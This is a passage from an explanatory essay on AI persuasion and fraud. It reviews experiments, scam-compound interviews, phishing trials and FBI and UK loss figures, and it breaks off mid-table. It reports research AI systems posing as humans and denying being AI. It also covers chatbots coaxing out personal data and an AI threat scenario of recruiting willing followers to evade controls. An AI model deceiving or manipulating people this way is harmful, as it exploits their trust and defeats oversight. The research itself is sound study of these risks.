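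Johnson was trading as much as persuading. Bribery and blackmail also depend on more than words, and *My brush with superhuman persuasion* concludes that they are the most effective ways to persuade someone. It argues that AI will easily become superhuman at persuasion because it can discover everyone's secrets and desires. If so, the danger would come from this leverage, and we could reduce it by limiting what AI systems know and own. A system with no money, secrets or favours to use would have to rely on words alone.

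The prediction about self-interest also needs a definition of "interest" to withstand this reply. If whatever a person chooses counts as in their interest, nobody can ever act against it. If interest means what the person would choose with full knowledge of the facts, then a retired teacher who puts her savings into a fake investment acts against her interest while believing the opposite. In most fraud, the swindler similarly offers what looks like a good trade but withholds the benefit, exploiting people's readiness to accept good deals.

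### A few willing people

Even if there is a nearby limit to persuasion, a dangerous AI might not need to be much better at it than people are. It could look for the few people who are easiest to convince and have them persuade others or do what it can't do itself, such as vouch for it, sign contracts and turn up at an office. Political movements and cults have grown in this way from a handful of committed followers. Some people are already strongly attached to particular chatbots, and a system could recruit from among them without any new persuasive powers.

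Such recruits would meet the same resistance as anyone else. Most would-be leaders fail, and those who succeed often need a crisis. Lenin had little success for years before the First World War gave him an opportunity. An AI could also wait for an opportunity, or support many recruits at once and concentrate on those who did well. Its success would still depend on how other people responded, so even perfect control over a few followers wouldn't guarantee much.

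### One per cent of 500

Much of the disagreement comes down to the difference between "someone" and "anyone". Suppose that an AI asks people for confidential records and that 1% comply. If it approaches 500 people, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one complies is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993

or 99.3%. On average, five people will give in, and the other 99% will refuse.

The same arithmetic shows how strict a standard "anyone" is. No human has come close to a 99% success rate with a serious request, yet a persuader with that rate would have only a 0.7% chance of persuading all 500 people.

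The AI's probability of success depends heavily on whether people decide independently. If the fiftieth person reports the message and the company warns everybody else, the AI has had only 50 chances, and its probability of success falls to about 39%. If everyone in the company discusses the message and decides together, the probability could be as low as 1%.

"1% comply" can also mean either that one person in 100 is gullible and the other 99 would never agree, or that everyone has a weak moment about one time in 100. If an AI messages 500 people once each, the results are nearly the same in both cases. But if it approaches each person 500 times, it still fails with 99% of people in the first case, while in the second it has a 99.3% chance of persuading each of them. Persistence can let an AI persuade anyone, rather than just someone, only if people's resistance varies from day to day and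 they don't become more suspicious with each attempt.

If an AI can persuade some people but not anyone it chooses, organisations can use the same defences they already use against human swindlers. The company can reduce the number of people who hold the records from 500 to five, which cuts the chance of a leak from 99.3% to 4.9%. It can also require two approvals, but this helps little if any two of the 500 employees can give them, because the AI still has a 96% chance of finding two who will. If two particular people have to agree, the chance falls to one in 10,000.

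If an AI could persuade anyone, a safeguard that relies on two particular people would fail, because both would give in. Choosing a stubborn person to guard a dangerous system would be pointless, as would relying on a committee to decide whether to switch it off. The only protection would be to keep the system from communicating with people who have something it is trying to get, or not to build it. That conclusion requires evidence that even the most resistant people give in, which any number of successes with the least resistant people would not provide.

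## Do today's AI systems persuade better than skilled people?

Until mid-2025, the best evidence suggested that AI systems and people were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found only seven studies up to that May that directly compared AI with human persuaders and met their inclusion criteria. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But results varied between studies by much more than chance would explain. Of the 12 comparisons, five used OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old, and in seven the model wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation.

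Most of the current evidence comparing AI with skilled persuaders comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. In 18,978 typed conversations, AI systems and 295 human persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their main measurements and analyses before collecting any data, so they couldn't later choose whichever comparison made the AI look better.

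### The contest

In the first three experiments, each target rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a policy, such as keeping the British monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money. A website then paired the target at random with an AI or a person, without revealing which, and the two took turns typing. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns. Afterwards the target rated their agreement again.

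People's ratings may change when they answer the same question twice or spend 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot. The researchers therefore used an active control, as in the better studies of chess lessons. Some targets chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. A persuader's effect is how much further its targets' ratings moved than the control group's.

The human persuaders ranged widely in skill. Some were ordinary members of the public from Prolific, the research website that also supplied the targets. Others were laypeople who had made it through a four-round persuasion tournament, which served as their practice, though they learned only whether they had advanced. The elite debaters came from the world championships of competitive debating. Each had about five practice conversations with real targets, totaling roughly an hour and a half.

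For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead. They had a strong incentive to try hard, since they earned £140 an hour, compared with about £12 for the targets, and could also win bonuses of £1,000.

### How far ahead the AI was

The AI beat every group. In the first two experiments, it moved opinion an average of 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. In the third, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it 5.9 points more, nearly twice as far. The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who disagreed with the policy at the start, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

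After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching. A tool let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the target, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

The human persuaders differed surprisingly little from one another. Within a group, the standard deviation of their effects was about 0.7 points, and the statistical model detected no individual differences among the elite debaters. The best individual, a coached debater, was an estimated 4.0 points behind the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of beating the AI.

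The size of the lead over the coached debaters therefore depends heavily on the units. It is 4 points on a 100-point scale, or an effect roughly 40% larger than theirs. It is also about six times the standard deviation among human persuaders, which would be a score of nearly 190 on an IQ-style scale. Someone could truthfully report that AI persuasion is already beyond the human range, but human persuaders differ very little from one another.

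It may be narrow because of the format. A stranger who can type only a few messages in 14 minutes has little chance to show talent, and a great fundraiser may depend on choosing whom to approach or on noticing a hesitation in someone's voice. If so, the trials also gave an unusually talented AI little chance to show its skill.

### Fifty-one words a message

The second experiment also included a slower AI. The researchers aimed for the debaters' averages from the first experiment, 51 words per message and 92 seconds between messages. They could impose the delay directly, but models that are supposed to write 51 words often write more or fewer. Each day, the researchers therefore gave each model a new target length:

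day's target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's own average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations it has completed. A model that had averaged 61 words by the halfway point would get a target of 41 words for the rest, to bring its overall average back to 51.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The targets' ratings of their partner may partly explain this. They rated the slower AI's arguments about 11.8 points weaker, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by about the same amount. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell only about half as much. They also found the slower AI more human.

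Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from giving people more information. They used software to count checkable claims and found that the limits had cut the number by about two-thirds. Across the groups of human persuaders and versions of the AI, the number of checkable claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining difference between AI and human persuaders.

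That fit is close, but it is based on a small number of group averages, so it doesn't mean that counting claims predicts 89% of how an individual will respond. Longer messages also contain more examples, polite phrases and answers to objections. And because the experiment limited length and speed together, it can't show which mattered more. It is good evidence that the AI's advantage depends on how much it writes, but weaker evidence that facts make the writing persuasive. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information made it less persuasive, which is another reason for caution about the role of facts.

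Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and with as strong a feeling among the targets that they had learned a lot. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but the targets apparently couldn't tell the difference in 15 minutes. A persuader that can make three claims in the time a debater needs for one therefore has an advantage even if its claims are often inaccurate.

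### "Three times" at a stake of £1

The fourth experiment measured donations of money rather than changes in a rating. Each target received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or the control AI. The canvassers' company had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice, because earlier work had found that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act.

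People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. These figures come from the paper's November version, which describes the AI as more than three times as effective. In the original June version, the figures were 17.2 and 6.4 pence, which is why Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, that the AI was "nearly 3x" as effective.

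The multiple compares increases over the control group, not the amounts people gave. If the control group had given 30 pence, an invented figure, the same result would look like this:

| Measure | AI | Canvassers | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pence above control, June version | 17.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Pence above control, November version | 21.3 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Total pence given, if the control group gave 30 | 51.3 | 36.6 | 1.4 |

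The multiple is also much less certain than the difference in pence. In the June version, the margin of error for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. At the top of that range, an AI that raised 17.2 pence would be only 1.3 times as effective. Near the bottom, the multiple would be enormous because the canvassers' effect would be close to zero. The margin of error for the difference between the AI and the canvassers ran from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

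The £1 limit also meant that no persuader could have done more than about 15 times as well as the canvassers, even if the control group had given nothing. A persuader 100 times as effective would have had to raise £6.60 per person.

The advantage might not be the same for larger sums. The money was a bonus that the targets had just received, and £1 was about five minutes' pay for them. The company's real donors had given an average of £36.50 each. When asked for that much, people may stop to check what they have read, or say no. They may also trust an experienced canvasser more. Hackenburg and colleagues list large and recurring donations among the things that still need testing.

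### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the targets back. Those from the first two experiments had typically had their conversations ten months earlier, and those from the canvasser experiments about five. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk substantially but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not detectable. The AI's effect was still larger than the human persuaders', but by much less than before.

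This was not true of donations. When targets from the fourth experiment received another £1, the conversation that had raised their first donation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and people who return after ten months may differ from those who don't. But the lasting change in opinions helps answer a common objection to such experiments, that the people being persuaded merely report what they think the researchers want to hear. A polite answer in October is unlikely to affect what the same person says the following September. The lasting change also counts against the idea that the AI's long messages overwhelmed people before they could think of objections. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, yet the AI's effect shrank by no larger a proportion than the human persuaders' effect did.

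### What other trials found

The closest comparison is *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which used a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money whenever a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. That answer was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Two of the paper's many authors, Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin, also worked on the expert trials.

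Most of the gap between Claude and the human persuaders came from the wrong answers. Claude talked people into wrong answers 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for humans. Both succeeded more than 85% of the time when they argued for correct answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. When Claude argued for wrong answers, that fell to 55%, and quiz takers lost money as a result. DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the same human persuaders, but it was better at promoting wrong answers.

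People also got somewhat better at resisting Claude during the quiz. Its lead fell from about 13 points at the first question to about 4 by the tenth, mainly on questions where it promoted the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Rejecting a human's wrong answer made no detectable difference.

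People need some way of finding out that an AI was wrong before they discount its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with an adviser and then answer again. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them only 21% of the time. Without this feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than an AI that was always right. In a comparison with human advisers, who were other participants rather than experts, participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the human 65%. Students had answered the questions no better than a coin toss, but the researchers chose ones that each participant had answered with confidence.

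Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with professional material. The chatbots raised support for cheaper tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots had an advantage, because the video lasted no more than a minute and couldn't answer questions. The result shows that a conversation with an AI can persuade people more than an advertisement does, which is useful to know if campaigns start replacing advertisements with chatbots. It doesn't show that the AI is more skilled than the people who made the video.

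When the AI isn't trying to persuade, its advantage may disappear. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another participant. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, and people rated its advice as considerably more convincing. But the average amount people said they would give was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

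The instructions probably explain much of this. Maier and colleagues asked for advice, not donations, and ChatGPT mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37. So a large volume of convincing text doesn't change people's decisions unless it argues for a particular choice.

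The clearest result against AI comes from real phone calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans. In a randomised experiment, *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers collected substantially less money than human callers. Switching to human callers after six days recovered much of the difference, but a year later the borrowers first called by an AI had still repaid slightly less and were more likely to miss further payments.

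This is a harder test than a £1 donation, because borrowers had to pay with their own money and had good reason to hang up. But the AI was older than all the models in the expert trials, since the team had already reported the result in February 2024, in *Better than Human?*. We can't tell from this study whether a current system would do better. We also can't tell which difference from the typed trials hurt the AI most, because there were several, including voice, real debts and unwilling targets.

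### Paid volunteers, typing to strangers

An obvious objection to the expert trials is that the participants were unusually good listeners. They were paid volunteers who stayed for 14 minutes, longer than most people would listen to a stranger's views on policy. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that the AI was already more persuasive in participants' first session, and that its lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, but they concede that people who would never volunteer might respond differently. These results support the claim that AI persuades better than people once someone is listening, but they don't show that it can get people to listen.

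Typing may also suit an AI better than a canvasser, who normally talks to people face to face. The researchers cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and in which skilled listening on video calls did not make people more persuasive. Those studies make it less likely that humans have a large advantage that typing hides, but they don't rule one out in fundraising or negotiation, where the persuader may need to notice that the other person is about to leave.

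The persuaders and targets were also strangers. The researchers accept that a text message from a friend can be unusually effective and that the AI's lead may not extend to people the target already trusts, and they offer no evidence that it does. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than debaters and canvassers, but nobody has tested them against these models.

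A less obvious problem is that the chat window may have slowed the human persuaders down, as the researchers acknowledge. To keep out AI-generated text, they disabled copying and pasting for everyone. Human persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message from scratch while the target waited. This matters more than the other limitations because the AI's advantage seems to come from speed and length. A canvasser who could paste in prepared paragraphs might close part of the gap without becoming any more skilled, but probably not all of it, because the AI can write a new paragraph in reply to whatever the target has just typed.

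### Insight or output?

When the AI in these trials could write no more than the debaters did, it tied with them. It should have won if it had the kind of insight that people who expect superpersuasion usually imagine, where a system understands its target better than any human could and finds the one thing that will persuade them.

A tie with coached champions is still impressive, because it suggests that the AI chooses what to say about as well as the best human persuaders the researchers could find. The AI may even be slightly better, since the coaching had let the debaters study what it would have written in their place, and some of their skill may have come from that. The tie doesn't show that the AI can read people in ways humans can't.

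Other trials hint that AI has some insight into people. In the 2025 debates between GPT-4 and people, which Francesco Salvi and others ran with 900 participants, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as age. Without them, it was only about as persuasive. Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates* describes GPT-4 as "64.4% more persuasive", which seems to be a misreading. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives 64.4% as a success rate and also mentions an 81.2% increase in the odds. These look like the same result, since 64.4 to 35.6 is odds of 1.81 to 1, or 81% better than even. But much larger trials have found that personal information adds very little, so the debates are weak evidence that AI has a special understanding of people.

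In the donation study, targets rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging giving that the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion and helping people plan how they would donate. Claude's instructions covered only one of the seven. Claude may have been better at all of them, but people who are impressed by a conversation also tend to rate every part of it highly.

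Style may matter too. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words like "completely" and "totally" more often than human persuaders did. When they analysed five features of its language together, this was the only one that helped explain its lead. Message length did not help explain it, a result that fits poorly with the expert trials. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive, so confident wording can't be the whole explanation. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. Human persuaders can also use flattery and confident wording.

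The AI's greater output remains the best-supported explanation for its advantage, and it is a kind of superiority. A debater may know 37 relevant facts about the monarchy but can't type them all in 14 minutes. Of the meanings of "smarter", this is closest to thinking faster, but the target's reading speed limits how much it helps. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 per conversation reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. If each doubling added as much, the AI would need about 1,500 claims to double its full effect of 13.9 points, and the target would have to read nearly two claims per second in a 14-minute conversation.

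## Can AI systems deceive people into giving up money or data?

In the trials of opinions and donations, people had little reason to resist. They lost nothing by changing their minds about the monarchy, and the £1 went to a real charity. In a fraud, the victim loses something and the persuader lies about it, so the victim has a reason to check, and discovering one lie can end the attempt. Stealing larger sums usually takes longer. Few people would send their savings to a stranger after a 14-minute chat, so some swindlers spend weeks or months gaining a victim's trust.

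Lying also has advantages, because a swindler can promise any return the victim would like and isn't limited, as an honest canvasser is, to what the charity really does with the money. It isn't obvious whether a system that is good at raising donations would be better or worse at fraud.

### Inside the scam compounds

In romance baiting, scammers build a close online relationship with someone, romantic or platonic, and then steer them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, mainly in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as victims of human trafficking. The rest included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

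The work has three stages. Low-level workers contact large numbers of people, build trust with the promising ones, and then hand them over to senior staff, who take the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. Most of that work is typing friendly messages, which a language model can do.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. But the researchers heard of no case in which an AI had handled the whole trust-building stage by itself, let alone the entire fraud. Insiders considered the final stage too important to leave to AI. They also said that trafficked workers still cost less than an AI model for holding the conversations.

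These organisations have a strong incentive to use whatever brings in the most money. As of 2025, they used AI to write faster and in more languages, but left the hardest persuasion to their best people. This suggests that the AI systems of the time were not obviously better than skilled swindlers at the decisive moment, though managers may instead have been unwilling to risk weeks of work on an experiment. It is weaker evidence about later models.

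### A week of messages

The same researchers tested whether an AI could build trust with people. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant was to message two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI system, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that posed as a person. It made typing errors, waited before replying and denied being an AI if asked. Of the 32 people who started, 10 dropped out, leaving 22.

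At the end, participants rated both partners on several standard scales of trust and connection. The AI scored higher overall. If the two partners really inspired equal trust, a lead that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000. The lead was clearest on emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (4 in 1,000), and on feelings of connection (20 in 1,000). It was weaker on reliability and on trust in online communication, and could more easily be due to chance there (76 and 85 in 1,000).

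On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%.

Those percentages are very uncertain. They most closely match 10 of 22 people installing the AI's app and 4 of 22 installing the human's, which would give 95% confidence intervals of about 27 to 65% and 7 to 39%. Because the same people met both partners, the strength of the result also depends on how many installed only one of the apps. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The two partners also recommended different apps, for different reasons, and some people may have had more use for a productivity app than for a puzzle game.

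The human partners whom the AI beat were amateurs recruited from a university. They had six hours of training over two days and took part as one of their regular work duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and probably do better. The debaters and canvassers in the expert trials set a much higher standard, although as far as anyone knows they had no experience of fraud.

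Part of the AI's advantage may again have come from the number of messages it sent. Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI rather than to the human partner, and several praised it as a good listener. It was available all day and restarted the conversation when it lapsed. Nobody limited the AI to the number of messages that the human partners sent, so the trial can't separate its skill from its attentiveness. In a real fraud, constant attentiveness would be just as useful to the scammer.

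Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending money, because it is free and can be undone in seconds. The partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had good reason to think the app was safe. Ethics rules prevented the study from taking money, and the researchers warn against reading the 46% as a forecast of financial losses. Participants had also agreed to talk every day, whereas a swindler's targets can stop replying at any time. Even so, 10 people dropped out, some because they had lost interest.

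### How well did the AI hide?

Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One was reassured when the AI claimed to be typing between work projects. In a separate test, the researchers asked three models with similar instructions a total of 300 times whether they were AI, and none admitted it.

After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI and asked participants which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly, whereas guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The messages must have contained clues that participants explained away while they believed both partners were human. The deception seems to have worked because nobody was looking for it. Gressel and colleagues instead attribute the result to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they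 were, but that bias wouldn't help people identify which partner was the AI.

Software also had trouble detecting romance-baiting scams. The researchers generated 250 simulated conversations, covering only the contact and trust-building stages, and ran them through three filters that AI companies offer for detecting harmful content. None of the filters correctly flagged any of the conversations, because friendly messages are harmless until someone asks for money. One of the same filters caught nearly 98% of simulated tax scams, which are full of threats and demands.

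### AI-written phishing

Phishing is sending messages that falsely appear to come from a trustworthy source, to trick people into clicking a link or revealing information. It is easier to test than scams that require a long relationship with the victim.

The best comparison with human experts is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Spear phishing means tailoring each message to its recipient. The researchers compared click rates for four kinds of email:

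| Emails | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Control emails | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI without help | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person able to make changes | 56% |

The AI matched the experts but didn't beat them. That is still very useful to a swindler, because the AI can write many more emails. Suppose an expert can research and write 20 tailored emails in a day. At a 54% click rate, they would get about 11 clicks. A perfect persuader sending the same number would get 20. An AI no more persuasive than the expert would get 5,400 clicks from 10,000 emails.

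In 2025, Reuters and the security researcher Fred Heiding tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link (Heiding and Lermen, 2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*). Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

The trial shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people, but it included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show whether AI-written ones fool more people. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters also chose the nine emails from several dozen, picking those they thought most likely to work, so the results partly reflect their judgment. But the volunteers knew they had joined a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

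Reuters cites the security firm Proofpoint's finding that 5.8% of the simulated phishing emails companies sent to their own employees in 2024 succeeded. The equivalent figure for the AI's emails is 4.5%, since 12 of the 268 sent to the volunteers worked. The 11% isn't comparable with Proofpoint's figure because it is a share of people, some of whom received three emails, rather than a share of emails. Employees and retired people differ in too many ways to draw a firm conclusion, but the comparison gives no sign that the AI's emails were unusually persuasive.

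A click is also only the first step towards a loss. One of the volunteers who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, told Reuters that he had given his credit card details in response to a real phishing email the previous Christmas. His bank blocked the $200 charge, so the scammer got no money even though the deception had worked.

### Chatbots that ask for personal details

People may also give away information in a seemingly ordinary conversation with a chatbot. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which they had made by giving three open models four sets of instructions each. One version of each model was an ordinary chatbot. The others tried to collect personal information by asking for it outright, by first helping with whatever the user wanted, or by being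 sympathetic and supportive. Participants learned the purpose of the study only at the end.

More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the data-collecting chatbots disclosed something. When the researchers instead offered people a more personalised chat in return for filling in a form, only 24% disclosed anything. However, people could skip the form and still complete the study, whereas they had to talk to the chatbot.

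The data-collecting chatbots also obtained far more personal details than the ordinary one, but much of the difference may have come from asking for them. The ordinary chatbot rarely asked in about 85% of its conversations, so the difference is weak evidence of persuasive skill.

The chatbots that asked outright collected as much personal information as those that were helpful first, and both collected more than the sympathetic ones. But people were also more likely to lie to the direct and helpful chatbots. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false information, either by checking answers against participants' Prolific records or because the answer was plainly made up. Of these, 33 came from conversations with the direct or helpful chatbots and four from conversations with the sympathetic ones. People also saw the sympathetic chatbots as less of a privacy risk, and trusted them about as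 much as the ordinary chatbot.

Tact mainly affected how honest the answers were. A human interviewer could presumably have used the same tact, but Zhan and colleagues didn't test one. The largest of the three models collected the most information, but that may not mean more capable models are more persuasive. It also tended to ask several questions at once, and people complained that it asked for too much.

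Most of the information was not very sensitive. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, and health and income less often. A scammer could still use someone's job and hobbies to tailor a later email.

### What the fraud figures count

Researchers can't take people's savings to see how it is done, so the only evidence about large losses comes from real crimes. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the AI-linked losses for the main kinds of fraud:

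| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | over $30 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | over $19 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4% |

(In business email compromise, criminals typically pose as an executive or a supplier to get a company to send them money.)

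The FBI says the AI figures may be too low, and interviews with scam compound insiders suggest it is right. Americans lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud alone in 2025, and the FBI attributes much of that fraud to compounds in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. Every recent insider Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT. If those insiders were typical, AI played some part in far more than 7% of investment fraud, but victims had no way of knowing.

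The label "related to AI" can also mislead in the other direction, because AI may not have done the persuading. A victim may mention AI because a fake fund claimed to use it to pick shares, even if people wrote all the messages. Where AI did write them, it may only have translated what a human swindler wanted to say.

The average AI-linked complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This difference may reflect the kinds of fraud in which people notice AI, rather than greater persuasive power. Investment fraud, which has an average loss of about $118,000 whether or not AI is involved, makes up 71% of AI-linked losses but only 41% of all losses.

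The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimates for all internet crime and for cryptocurrency fraud are also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by roughly the same factor to allow for unreported crime. The adjustment may be reasonable, but it adds no information about AI.

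The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025 and has not published figures for 2026, so its data can't show a trend yet.

British figures go back further, but they don't separate out AI. UK Finance, which represents the banks, tracks frauds in which criminals trick people into making a bank transfer themselves. LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* reports that losses from these frauds rose by 19% in 2025 while the number of cases rose by 7%, so the average loss grew by about 11%. More persuasive swindlers could have caused this, but so could a shift towards investment fraud, where losses per case are high. Investment fraud losses rose by 40% to £221.5 million, and that rise accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total increase.

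Two figures count against the idea that AI is simply driving up fraud losses. Losses to swindlers who impersonate a bank or the police fell by 12%, although voice cloning should make such impersonation easier. Better defences at the banks may have outweighed its effect. Total losses were also slightly below the £583.2 million of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Eastern Eye's *AI-powered investment scams cost Britons £221m* attributes the entire investment total to AI in its headline but gives no figure for AI's share.

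### Better lies or more of them?

Officials describe AI as making fraud both cheaper and more convincing. UK Finance told reporters that AI "lowers the barrier to entry", and the FBI warned that criminals can now operate on a scale that used to be impossible. Neither has measured how much each change contributes, and the loss figures can't reveal it. The total depends on three things:

losses = people approached × share who pay × average loss

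Suppose scammers approach 100,000 people, and 0.1% of them pay, losing $20,000 each. That makes 100 victims and $2 million in losses. If AI doubles the share who pay, there will be 200 victims and $4 million in losses. The totals are the same if AI instead doubles the number of people approached without being any more persuasive. The FBI's complaint data can't distinguish these cases because it covers only victims who report their losses, not the far larger number of people who deleted the message.

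Losses could rise even if AI made the swindlers less persuasive. If it let them approach ten times as many people but halved the share who paid, there would be 500 victims and $10 million in losses.

The trials suggest that the risk comes more from the number of people AI can target than from its skill at deceiving them. AI matched human experts at writing phishing emails, but the people it beat at gaining trust were amateurs with brief training. None of these trials showed AI taking more from people than a skilled swindler could. In the one experiment with substantial sums of real money, an older AI collected less on overdue loans than human callers did.

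Lower costs would also change whom scammers pursue. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they soon drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts, because building trust takes so much work. Suppose a month of conversation costs $200 in labour and a successful scam brings in $20,000. Scammers would then profit only from pursuing people who have at least a 1% chance of giving in. If AI cut the cost to $2, the threshold would fall to 0.01%, and scammers could afford to spend months on people they now drop as too poor or too wary. The insiders said AI was not yet cheap enough in 2025 to replace forced labour in long conversations, but the price of using AI models has been falling.

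## Does expertise protect people from persuasion?

People whom scammers give up on as too wary may credit their intelligence or professional training. Elon Musk, however, wrote on X on 19 October 2026 that many people would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences and I might be one of them". *Elon Musk Admits Super-Persuasive AI Might Fool Him* (Barrington, 2026) explains that being "one-shotted" means falling for something completely on first contact. Musk was guessing about future systems, but psychologists have studied for decades whether intelligent or expert people resist ordinary persuaders better than others do.

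"Expertise" covers several things that might protect the payroll clerk. He may be clever, or an expert in something unrelated, such as chess. He may know payroll well enough to notice that the tax office never asks for staff records by email, or know enough about swindlers to be suspicious of a sudden deadline. His employer may also require a manager to approve every export, which isn't expertise but could protect the records when his judgement fails.

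### Taking in a message and giving in to it

In 1968, the American psychologist William McGuire pointed out that intelligence could make people either easier or harder to persuade. A message has to get through two stages:

chance of influence = chance of taking the message in × chance of yielding to it

Intelligent people are better at following a message, which makes the first chance higher. They are also better at finding holes in it, which makes the second lower. Here is how that might work for a complicated investment pitch, with invented figures:

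| Reader's ability | Takes it in | Yields, having taken it in | Changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
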